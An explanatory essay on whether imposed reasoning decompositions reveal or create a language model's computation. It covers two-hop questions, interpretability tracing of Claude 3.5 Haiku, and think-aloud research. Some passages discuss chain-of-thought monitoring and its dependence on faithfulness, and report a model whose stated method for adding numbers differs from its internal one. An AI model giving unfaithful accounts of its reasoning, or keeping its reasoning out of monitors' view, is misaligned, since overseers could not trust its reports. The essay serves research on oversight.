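# Does Imposing a Human-Designed Reasoning Decomposition on a Model Reveal Its Computation or Create a New One?

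## What does it mean to impose a reasoning decomposition on a model?

A reasoning decomposition divides a problem into smaller problems whose answers combine to answer the original. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often design the decompositions themselves. They ask a model the smaller problems as subquestions, look for the subquestions' answers in the numbers inside the model, or train it to write out the steps. A decomposition is imposed when people choose the subquestions or steps, either directly or through a prompt they wrote, and apply them to a model.

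Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly, and also correctly answers each of the subquestions that researchers have divided it into. The subquestions may match the stages by which the model reached its first answer. Or the model may have reached that answer another way, and gone through the researchers' stages only because they asked it to.

### How a model gets from a question to an answer

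A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. To produce each new token, the network runs once on the text so far. This run is called a forward pass, and no text is written during it. The network consists of many layers, of two main kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions, and the layers between them process the information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Each layer passes the next a long list of numbers for every position, called the hidden state, and nobody assigns these numbers a meaning. The network turns the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The program around the network then picks one and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins.

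An intermediate step can therefore occur in the hidden states within one forward pass, where no one can see it without special tools. It can also occur in the text as part of a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models carry out several steps of reasoning, calls these two forms implicit and explicit reasoning. People can read a written step as a record of what the model has done, but the step is also input to every later forward pass, so writing it down changes the information the network can use.

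In the early 2020s, models wrote such steps mostly because they were prompted to. Developers now train "reasoning" models to work through a problem in text before answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these systems have become mainstream since January 2025. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), traces the company's confidence in this approach to results from mid-2023 and describes the training as letting models "form their own chains of thought". Steps that such a model chooses itself are part of how it ordinarily works, so a decomposition is imposed only when someone else dictates the steps.

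### The Dallas question

A model asked to complete the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas" should answer Austin. A person would probably first identify the state as Texas, then recall its capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question because its natural solution goes through an intermediate answer that the question doesn't name. They call that intermediate answer, Texas in this case, the bridge entity.

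Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, give the structure a compact notation. They treat each relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another. If *e*₁ is the starting entity and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two relations, then *r*₁(*e*₁) = *e*₂ is the bridge entity and *r*₂(*e*₂) = *e*₃ is the answer, so the whole question is *r*₂(*r*₁(*e*₁)). In the Dallas case:

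capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin

The question is useful because it is almost trivially easy. It has exactly one intermediate value, which has a one-word name and which anyone can check.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to find out whether it performs the two steps internally or takes a "shortcut". It might, for instance, have seen a similar sentence in training and memorised the ending. Dallas, Texas and Austin also often appear together in text, so a loose association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" might be enough. Any of these routes would produce "Austin", and the model could use more than one. Yang and colleagues expect a model's prediction to draw on several pathways at once, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to real multi-step inference.

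### Where the practice comes from

Three lines of work, with rather different aims, made decomposition a standard tool.

The vocabulary comes from multi-hop question answering, a field that from early on described questions by the steps a human reader would take to answer them. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) released about 113,000 questions, most of them written to require information from two Wikipedia articles. The team showed paid online workers a pair of paragraphs and asked them to write a question that needed both and mark the sentences that determined the answer. In one example, the question is when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, and then find his birthday. Earlier datasets had mostly supplied only answers, which Yang, Qi and colleagues thought made it hard for a system to learn the underlying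 reasoning.

The same year, a non-profit research group, Ought (2018), was developing what it called factored cognition, which meant splitting the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces, each for someone who does not know the big picture. Its motive was AI safety. A system that learns only from whether its final outputs are good may reach them by reasoning no one has inspected, and Ought wanted to supervise the reasoning itself. The first participants were people, not models. The project was openly constructive from the start. In a talk from May 2018, Ought said it wanted to find a way of reasoning that people would endorse rather than describe how they think in daily life, and it expected that making thinking explicit "will necessarily change how people think".

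Chain-of-thought prompting was introduced as a way to get better answers from models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight arithmetic problems with worked solutions by hand and put them in the prompt before a new problem. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution states that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 plus 6 is 11. A large enough model then tends to answer the new problem in the same manner. The examples determine what a step looks like, but not which steps the new problem needs. Wei and colleagues also claimed that a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour and suggests how it might have arrived at an answer. They added in brackets that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question, and much of the later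 dispute is about how seriously to take that caveat.

### Four ways to impose the steps

The most direct way to impose a decomposition is to prompt the model with subquestions. A user can tell the model to name the state containing Dallas before naming that state's capital, or can ask the two questions in turn and paste the first answer into the second question. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) uses subquestion prompts on two-hop questions in several languages. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that spend extra computation on answering, describes designs in which the model divides the problem and others in which people fix an outline and the model fills in the detail. It counts chain-of-thought prompting as an *implicit* decomposition, since the model writes steps without first listing the subproblems. People choose less of the decomposition in these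 methods than when they write every subquestion, but they still prompt the model to work in steps.

Testing on a subquestion dataset means asking a model the original question unchanged, then asking its subquestions separately. For example, the tester asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then which state contains Dallas, then what the capital of Texas is, and compares the three answers. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, built 1,000 such sets from HotpotQA. One source question asks in what year Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. Its subquestions ask which film that is (*End of Days*) and in what year the band did the promotion for *End of Days*. A small network trained on 400 annotated examples predicted where to split each question. Hand-written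 rules turned the pieces into grammatical subquestions, and another set of rules picked out the bridge entity, mostly from the titles of the two Wikipedia articles. Human annotators then checked and corrected the results. This procedure divides questions carefully, but it uses no information about how the tested systems arrive at their answers.

A researcher can also search the hidden states for the step's answer. The model receives only the original question, and the researcher uses the decomposition to decide what to search for. If the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step, something in its hidden states should represent Texas. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen value from a hidden state. In their work on two-hop prompts, Yang and colleagues use a method that needs no such training. They take the hidden state at the end of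 the phrase that describes the bridge entity (at "Dallas" in "the state containing Dallas"), convert it into probabilities over tokens as though it came from the final layer, and measure the probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. Researchers can also replace the part of the hidden state that seems to represent Texas with one for California and check whether the answer changes to Sacramento. These methods disturb the model less than a prompt does, and reading the hidden states alone does not disturb it at all. But people still choose what to look for, so a search for Texas will not reveal a step that nobody thought of.

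Finally, people can train the model on the steps. They might write out "Dallas is in Texas; the capital of Texas is Austin" and thousands of similar solutions for the model to imitate, or they might have the model write its own solutions and reward each step that a grader approves. Training that rewards or corrects individual steps is called process supervision. Ought's later tutorial on *Factored Cognition* contrasts "process-based" systems, built on task decompositions that people can understand, with "outcome-based" ones, where training supervises only the final result. An outcome-based method would reward "Austin" however the model got there. Unlike the other three ways, training changes the network, so the effects of the decomposition last beyond a single conversation and carry over to questions where no one mentions steps. The model may therefore work out the answer to the Dallas question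 differently after training than it did before.

### The question's structure and the model's computation

It is easy, in all this, to run together three things that happen to share a shape.

One is the structure of the task. Dallas is in Texas, Austin is the capital of Texas, and the wording of the question nests one relation inside the other. These facts don't depend on any language model, and they don't determine how even a person would find the answer. Someone could go through a list of the fifty state capitals and check whether each one's state contains Dallas, while a resident of Austin might just know. Arithmetic problems can also be broken down in more than one way. For example, 25 × 16 equals both 20 × 16 plus 5 × 16 and 100 × 4. Both decompositions are correct, and you can't tell from the answer, 400, which one someone used.

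The literature does not always separate the structure of a question from the way a model answers it. In *HotpotQA*, Yang and colleagues rightly wrote that breaking a question into consecutive single-hop questions would be "one strategy" for answering it. The 2024 work on hidden states is similarly cautious and defines its prompts as ones that *humans* can complete in two hops. But Tang and colleagues say that the designer of a multi-hop question expects it to require a model to retrieve a chain of sentences and reason over them, which is a prediction about models based on the form of a question. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* suggests that a model explaining itself freely may diverge from "the task's true decomposition". That phrase is fine if it means a correct chain of facts, but if it means that a model which reaches the answer "Austin" another way has reasoned falsely,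 it treats a property of the question as a standard for the model's reasoning.

The unaided computation is what the model does with the original question when no one supplies or demands steps. It depends on the particular network and possibly on the question, since a model may infer one capital and have memorised another. For a reasoning model, it includes any chain of thought the model writes without being asked to. We have to examine the model to find out what this computation is, because we can't work it out from the question about Dallas alone.

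The scaffolded computation is what the model does together with the prompt or program that imposes the decomposition. If a prompt requires the model to name the state first, the model writes "Texas", and the forward pass that produces "Austin" then has "Texas" in its input. That pass has an easier problem than the original, because half of the work is already done. The scaffolded computation has a Texas step because the prompt put one there. The correct final answer does not show whether the unaided computation had one too.

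### Why the difference matters

People increasingly decide whether to trust a model by reading its reasoning steps. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use, and says this monitoring has so far relied partly on chains of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring chains of thought as a promising addition to other safeguards, but warn that the method is imperfect and may be fragile.

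All of this depends on the reasoning being faithful, meaning that the stated steps match the process that produced the answer. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, urges developers to measure the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of their models' chains of thought. A developer can more or less guarantee clarity and coherence by prescribing the form of the steps, because both are properties of the text. But prescribing the form does nothing to make the steps faithful, because faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the model's computation.

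Safety researchers also draw conclusions from what models cannot do without written steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) argues that if models struggle with even two hops in their hidden states, the far longer reasoning needed to cause serious harm may have to appear in text, where a monitor could catch it. This argument depends on what models can do without written steps, which their performance on separate subquestions cannot show.

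The same gap affects judgements of competence. Yang and colleagues point to model editing, in which engineers alter a single fact stored in a network. Suppose they change the model's record of Dallas's location from Texas to Oklahoma. A model that finds the capital by first identifying the state will now answer Oklahoma City, but one that has memorised the whole phrase will still answer Austin, even though it answers both subquestions in line with the edit.

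## What would show that a decomposition reveals the computation and does not create it?

Written out in full, the usual argument from a subquestion test to a claim about how a model reasons goes like this:

1. The model answers each subquestion correctly.
2. The answers to the subquestions together give the answer to the original question.
3. Therefore the model answers the original question by working through the subquestions.

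A model could answer every subquestion correctly, and the answers could combine to solve the problem, even if the model takes a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" when given the original question alone. Its answers to the subquestions show what it can do when asked them, and the fact that they combine to give the solution is a property of the task. The decomposition reveals how the model handles the original question only if the model does the same thing with that question alone as it does when someone asks it the subquestions.

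### When the missing premise fails

Researchers rely on the same premise when a model does badly. If it gets one part of a task right but fails the whole task, they tend to conclude that it knows the part but fails to use it. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, tested whether this conclusion follows. They adapted a psychology experiment called the Director Task for models that take pictures as well as text. Each picture shows three or four numbered blocks on a table, with a figure called the director facing the model from the far side. A partition hides the largest block from the director, who says "move the largest block". The expected answer is the largest block that the director can see.

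Tests of whether a model can act on another person's view commonly begin with a subquestion about what that person, the director, can see. Guo and colleagues ran the task with and without that subquestion, keeping the rest of the prompt byte-identical, and repeated each version five times on 160 scenes. Adding the subquestion made six GPT models choose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, even though the models mostly reported correctly what the director could see. Without it, five of the six chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. A tester who ran only the usual version would have concluded that these models can't act on another person's view, even though the subquestion caused most of the errors.

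Researchers also cannot simply correct for this effect, because its direction differed between two versions of the task. In an earlier version, with different pictures and wording, asking the visibility question first raised the average share of correct moves across nine models from 12.0% to 59.3% instead of lowering it. Guo and colleagues could not say which of the differences between the two designs reversed the effect.

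### Two models that answer everything alike

Answers alone reveal little about how a model computed them. Suppose two models can each name the state capital for any U.S. city. Model A stores a table that pairs each city with its state's capital, so it goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". It also stores each city's state and each state's capital, and it retrieves the state whenever a city's name appears in its input, but it doesn't use the state to answer questions about the capital. Model B has no direct table, so it retrieves the state and then looks up that state's capital.

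Model A: answer = table(city)

Model B: answer = capital(state(city))

The two formulas give the same result for every city, so the models agree on the original question. They also agree on both subquestions. When told to name the state first, both write "Texas", then "Austin". This transcript shows a step that model B takes anyway, but in model A the prompt makes the answer depend on the state when it otherwise wouldn't. Reading the transcripts or asking more questions of the same kinds can't distinguish the models, and neither can searching their hidden states for Texas, because both retrieve it. Replacing the internal value "Texas" with "California" while each model is working on the Dallas question does distinguish them, because model B then answers Sacramento and model A still answers Austin.

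*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact mathematical example of two different mechanisms that behave identically. It compares a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another with a chain in which signals travel only forwards. At a given delay, the two respond identically to every input, although they differ on a measure of how integrated a system is (0.28 bits for the looped network, zero for the chain). No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. If one unit goes unrecorded, however, quite different mechanisms can produce identical recordings, and researchers have to intervene on that unit to tell them apart. In an openly available language model, researchers can record every number, but they don't know in advance which numbers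 hold the state.

According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), most theorists count a lookup table as computationally distinct from a thinking system, even if it reproduces that system's outward behaviour. The difference also matters for model editing, since correcting a fact about a state would change model B's answers but leave model A's table unchanged. Both designs have rough counterparts in real networks. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which a hidden representation of the bridge entity accompanied the model's answer, and others in which "shortcut neurons" linked the first entity directly to the last.

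### Five tests

Real models make mistakes and contain far more than a few tables, so they give researchers more evidence than the toy case does. Five tests, which vary considerably in strength, can help determine whether a decomposition describes the model's unaided computation.

The least demanding test is whether the intermediate value is present at all during an unaided run. If a probe can read Texas from the hidden states while the model works on the Dallas question, the information is available at that point, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might decode the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word in any meaningful sense. Model A passes this test without using the state. A negative result doesn't show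 that the value is absent, since the network may encode Texas in a form that the probe can't read.

A stronger test is whether the answer depends on the value, and this dependence distinguishes model A from model B. Millière and Buckner borrow a definition of cause from the philosophy of science: X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. One common intervention, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls an interchange intervention, sets a variable to the value it would have had with a different input. For example, a researcher might run the model on a question about Los Angeles, copy the numbers that seem to represent California, and paste them into the run about Dallas.

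It is hard to change the state while keeping everything else fixed. If the copied numbers also carry the city's name, model A will look up Los Angeles in its table and answer Sacramento, just as model B does. Copying from a sentence about "the Golden State" that names no city would reduce this risk. If the answer changes for only sixty cities in a hundred, the model may go through the state for some cities and not for others, or use both routes at once. Showing that the answer depends on one value also doesn't establish the rest of the decomposition. Matching a whole network to an algorithm takes many such interventions and raises further problems.

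Mistakes are a third kind of evidence, and collecting them requires no access to the model's internals. If a model finds the capital by first identifying the state, then when it wrongly places a town in Oklahoma, it should answer Oklahoma City. The specific wrong answer matters because the two errors could occur together for another reason. A model that has read little about a small town will probably be unsure of both the state and the capital, whichever route it takes.

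Error rates can also be evidence against a decomposition. Suppose that, out of 100 cities, a model names the right state for 90 and the right state capital for 95. Then for at least 5 cities it got the capital right but the state wrong. Unless a second mistake happened to cancel the first, it can't have derived those capitals from the states it named. Even this inference depends on a smaller version of the missing premise, that the model retrieves the same state when asked for the capital as when asked for the state.

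The scaffold should also not change the model's performance. Researchers can check this by giving the model the same questions with and without the imposed steps, then comparing which questions it gets wrong as well as how many. Guo and colleagues recommend such paired prompts for any test that elicits a report before scoring an action. A large difference shows that the steps changed something, but not necessarily that the unaided model lacked them. Model B might retrieve Texas only weakly and sometimes lose it, so writing the word down would raise accuracy even though the model was already taking that step. Finding no difference is also weak evidence, because Model A gives the same answers with and without the scaffold even though the scaffold completely changes how it gets them.

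Finally, the proposed decomposition should fit better than its rivals. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines a task as a function from inputs to outputs, and treats each algorithm that might solve it as a separate hypothesis with its own intermediate variables. For 25 × 16, the intermediate values are 320 and 80 if one adds partial products, and 100 if one calculates 100 × 4. Most current models could answer the subquestions of either decomposition, so success on one set doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. The two decompositions do predict different results under intervention. If a researcher changes an internal 320 to 340, a model that adds partial products should answer 420, while one that calculates 100 × 4 should still answer 400. This comparison can only eliminate rivals that someone has thought of. It may also fail to favor either decomposition, because both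 can be correct if one is a more detailed version of the other.

### Three ways to create a computation

Suppose tests show that a model takes a decomposition's steps only when someone imposes them. Saying that the decomposition created the computation could then mean three different things.

The scaffold may *select* a procedure that the model already has. A model with both a direct table and a two-step route could use the table by default and switch to the two steps when a prompt mentions states. The Director Task results look like selection. Guo and colleagues classified how Qwen3.8-27B interpreted "the largest block" in each of its chains of thought. The share that took it to mean the largest block in the model's own view rose from 12% without the subquestion to 39% with it. The model could read the request either way under both prompts, and the subquestion changed how often it chose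 each reading. Guo and colleagues note that a chain of thought need not match the process behind the answer, but they also found signs of the same shift in the six GPT models, which return no chains of thought. When they reworded the request as "Which number does the director want you to move?", those models chose the hidden block 12 to 76 percentage points less often.

The scaffold may instead *assemble* a new procedure from existing skills. This happens when model A is told to name the state first. It could already find a city's state and a state's capital, but it had never used the first result to get the second when answering this question. The prompt supplies the order of the steps, and model A writes "Texas" in the first step and uses it in the second. Without the prompt, it looks up the answer in its table again. Its success under the scaffold is good evidence that it has both skills,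 but not that it combined them before the prompt.

Training can put the procedure into a network's weights, the numbers it keeps from one conversation to the next. Pan and colleagues describe pretrained models that guessed superficially plausible answers when the text contained distracting facts. Further training moved them to a different mechanism that retrieved the intermediate entities in sequence. After such training, the steps are part of the unaided computation. Someone who examined only the finished network could then correctly report that the decomposition reveals how it works, even though the decomposition made it work that way during training.

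### Unaided under which conditions?

A sceptic might object that no run is unaided. A model always receives a particular string of words under particular settings, and "Reply with the city only" may affect what it does as much as "Name the state first". If so, a researcher who compares a scaffolded run with an "unaided" one is only comparing two prompts, and has no special reason to treat either as the model's own way of working.

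There is good evidence that no wording is neutral. When Guo and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence saying that a computer program had drawn the picture, the share of one model's replies that combined a correct report with the hidden block fell by 13.3 percentage points.

Asking a model not to write out steps doesn't reliably stop it from doing so. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, switched off the "thinking mode" in which models reason at length before they reply. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still wrote out explicit inferences in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer raised the average share of bare answers on such questions from near zero to roughly 40% across five models, and lowered average accuracy by about 15 percentage points. A ban on written steps is therefore itself an intervention, and what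 a model does under the ban may differ from what it does without it.

The sceptic is right about the prompts, but this only means that a claim about unaided computation has to name its conditions. For example, a researcher can test whether a given version of the model, with its thinking mode off, retrieves the state before the capital for most large cities when asked with a specific wording, and can then try twenty other wordings to see how far the result holds. "The model finds the state first" is too vague to test. Prompts also differ in how much of the decomposition they supply. "Name the state first" specifies a step and when to take it, while the original Dallas question contains only a hint, the word "state".

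### What psychologists learned from thinking aloud

Psychologists met the same problem when they asked people to describe their thoughts while working on a task. They call the degree to which a way of observing a process changes it "reactivity". *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) distinguishes reactivity from inaccuracy, since a person may accurately describe a thought process that talking has altered. Similarly, a model's written steps could faithfully describe its computation with the scaffold and still be a poor guide to its computation without it.

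Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave the classic account of when talking should affect thinking. They argued that people can report what they are currently attending to, which is held in short-term memory. If the thought is already in words, saying it aloud shouldn't change or slow the thinking. If it is an image, finding the words may slow the person down. But if the experimenter asks for something the person would not otherwise have attended to, such as a reason for each move, the person has to generate it, which can change the course of their thinking.

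Much of the evidence they reviewed fitted this view. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell letter patterns apart and 20 worked in silence. The groups solved similar numbers of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. Newell and Simon had compared 7 people who thought aloud while looking for proofs in logic with 64 who had worked on the same two problems silently. This comparison was more thorough because it covered the steps people tried, including dead ends, as well as the solutions they found. Both groups explored essentially the same possibilities about equally often.

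Asking for reasons had a different effect. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between pegs, and required some of them to state a reason for every move. Those people solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did much better on a harder puzzle afterwards. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who gave reasons needed fewer moves whether they gave them aloud or silently. So having to find reasons changed their performance, and speaking made little difference.

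Ericsson and Simon also discussed experimenters who ask about specific steps, which is closer to an imposed decomposition than letting people talk freely. They predicted especially large disturbances when the questions rest on a theory that doesn't describe the information people are using. They also thought the answers were weak evidence, because a person asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" may say yes without remembering anything about the solution. It is much better evidence if the person mentions X unprompted while working.

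Later research has mostly supported the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) cites a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) of 94 studies, which found that simply voicing one's thoughts left performance unchanged, while being asked for more, such as explanations, improved it. There are exceptions, including one that nobody has explained well. In one study, older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns, but did no better on three other tasks. Younger adults gained nothing.

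Russo and colleagues produced the results that fit the theory least well. They gave 24 students four tasks, and each student did each task under a different condition. Compared with silence, thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose the better of two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. Averaged over all four tasks, the effect was not statistically significant. Ericsson and Simon could explain the addition result, since the task puts a heavy load on short-term memory, but the gambles met their conditions for safe thinking aloud. Each figure comes from only six students, so the exact sizes are unreliable. Still, an average near zero can result from effects in opposite directions, which is a reason for caution about the meta-analysis too. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check for reactivity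 in each case and not rely on a theory to rule it out.

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and a control group of 60 play without being asked to talk. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the control group 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The think-aloud group also took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118.

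Wurgaft and colleagues then compared which problems each group found hard. Success rates on individual problems correlated at 0.79 between the think-aloud and control groups, close to the 0.83 between random halves of the think-aloud group. Talking seems to have slowed people down without changing which problems they found hard. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers discarded about a fifth of the think-aloud trials, where the recordings contained nothing relevant, and could not apply the same filter to the control group, which made no recordings.

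We can't assume that this result carries over to language models, or that a plain request to think step by step is harmless, because the human result depends on silent people being able to think for as long as they like. Silence removes only their report. A model that has to answer immediately must settle the first word of its answer in a single forward pass, so banning written steps also removes computation. In Ericsson and Simon's account, spoken thoughts are also in short-term memory before anyone says them. This may not be true of a model's written steps. When a model writes "Texas", that may be the first time Texas appears anywhere in the process.

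In other respects, models are much easier to study than people. Russo and colleagues pointed out that there is no perfect record of human thought to check people's reports against. Researchers can, however, inspect and change the internals of an open model. They can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times, adding or removing one line of the prompt, without earlier attempts affecting later ones. This isn't possible with a person, because naming the state containing Dallas can affect how they answer the next question.

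## What do models compute when nobody asks for steps?

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced how it arrived at "Austin" as the next word. The model produced the answer in a single forward pass, so it could not write "Texas" first. Most research on unaided computation uses this condition. It restricts reasoning models, which normally write out steps before answering, but it confines any intermediate step to the hidden states.

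### The Dallas question inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, which approximately reproduces the original's internal activity using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active on any one input, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a place or a word the model is about to produce. The researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activated them. For the Dallas prompt, they graphed which active features strengthened which others, kept the most influential features and grouped them by hand.

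In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" separately activated features that push the model to name a capital city. Both groups strengthened the features for saying "Austin". The graph therefore includes the Texas step from the human decomposition, but the second step looks a little different from the formula capital(Texas). The model seems to combine an influence towards Texas with a separate one towards capital cities, and Austin fits both.

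Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and made the model name other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not have adjusted the groups to fit the results.

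In the most direct test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the corresponding features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They transferred only the features they had labelled as California, which reduces the risk of copying the city's name along with the state. Model A from the earlier example would still have answered "Austin".

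However, Lindsey and colleagues say that this two-step reasoning coexists with "shortcut" reasoning on the same prompt. Some of the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" does not go through Texas, so Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles both model A and model B.

The Dallas result is good evidence that one model used an internal Texas step on one prompt, but it doesn't show how often models do this. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they think they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can miss a step that consists of choosing which earlier words to attend to.

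### How the same model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers differently from the way most people learn at school. The school method for adding 36 and 59 is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path approximates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a number near 92. Another deals only with the last digits. It contains a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table and represents adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature leads to another for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

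When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the computation in that conversation and found the same features as before. The model's explanation is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and it shares a step with the internal computation, since both use the last digit of 6 + 9. But the model gets the tens digit from the approximate path rather than by carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data but learns to do arithmetic through a different process, so its explanations need not match its computation.

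This is the clearest known case of a model stating one decomposition and using another. The model is small and gave its explanation after answering, so this isn't evidence that a chain of thought written before an answer is equally unreliable. The graph is also incomplete, so it is better evidence that the paths it shows exist than that other paths don't.

The last-digit feature was active in contexts that don't look like addition. In one, the model was predicting the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, is the sum of the volume number, which ends in 6, and the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A person writing subquestions for this task would probably ask when the volume came out and not include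 a sum.

Elsewhere the human decomposition fits the model's arithmetic better. The model completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and the graph contains an intermediate 9. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9" by default, but when the text indicates that a multiplication is still to come, they also feed into later features that use the 9 to reach 27.

This method does not require researchers to choose a step in advance, so its results can also contradict their expectations. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write the second line of a couplet without planning its rhyme, and to find a rhyming word only at the end. But for a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.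 When they injected a different planned word into 25 poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time.

### Through the intermediate value or straight to the answer

Measuring how often a decomposition matches a model's computation requires many questions of different kinds. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested language models on 18 tasks that people can solve in two steps, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* Each task has the form *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* gives the intermediate value and *g* turns it into the answer. One task goes from a film to its director to the director's year of birth. Others go from a word to its antonym to the antonym's Spanish translation, or from a number *x* to *x* + 100 to twice that sum.

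Khandelwal and Pavlick showed the model ten pairs of inputs and answers, such as film titles with years, and then a new input. They didn't name the relations linking inputs to answers, because wording like "the mother of the singer of" might itself encourage a model to work in steps. The same worry applies to the Dallas prompt, which mentions a state and so could impose a little of the decomposition.

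To detect the intermediate value they used the logit lens, the kind of decoding that Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had applied to two-hop prompts. At each layer it gives a ranking of possible tokens, and they scored the intermediate value by its reciprocal rank:

score = 1 / (position in the ranking)

A value scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth. The researchers measured how strongly a value appeared by its highest score at any layer. When a task's steps could go in either order, they looked for both possible intermediate values. For example, one can translate an English word into Spanish and then find its antonym, or find the antonym first.

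The main analysis used Llama 3 3B, a small open model from Meta, and included only examples where the model had answered both steps and the whole question correctly. In the antonym task, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish word. In the film task, the lens showed no trace of the director before the year of birth. Whether a trace appeared could also differ between similar tasks, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result, and adding 100 and doubling the result.

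Most individual examples fell at one end of the scale or the other, with 82% across the tasks scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the high-scoring processing "compositional" and the low-scoring processing "direct" or "idiomatic". They do not give an overall percentage for each, which would mostly reflect their choice of tasks. The strength of the intermediate value correlated only weakly with accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22), so models do not use direct processing only when they are failing.

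The geometry of the model's word representations predicted the route much better. A model stores each token as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For some tasks, roughly the same displacement leads from every input to its answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated this displacement from 100 examples of each task and measured how well it predicted the rest. The better it predicted them, the less the intermediate value appeared (r² = 0.65 in Llama 3 3B, with an average of 0.66 across the models they tested). They hypothesize that training can turn a two-step mapping into a single basic operation, and that models go through the intermediate value when they have no such operation. This is a plausible reading of a correlation across about a dozen tasks.

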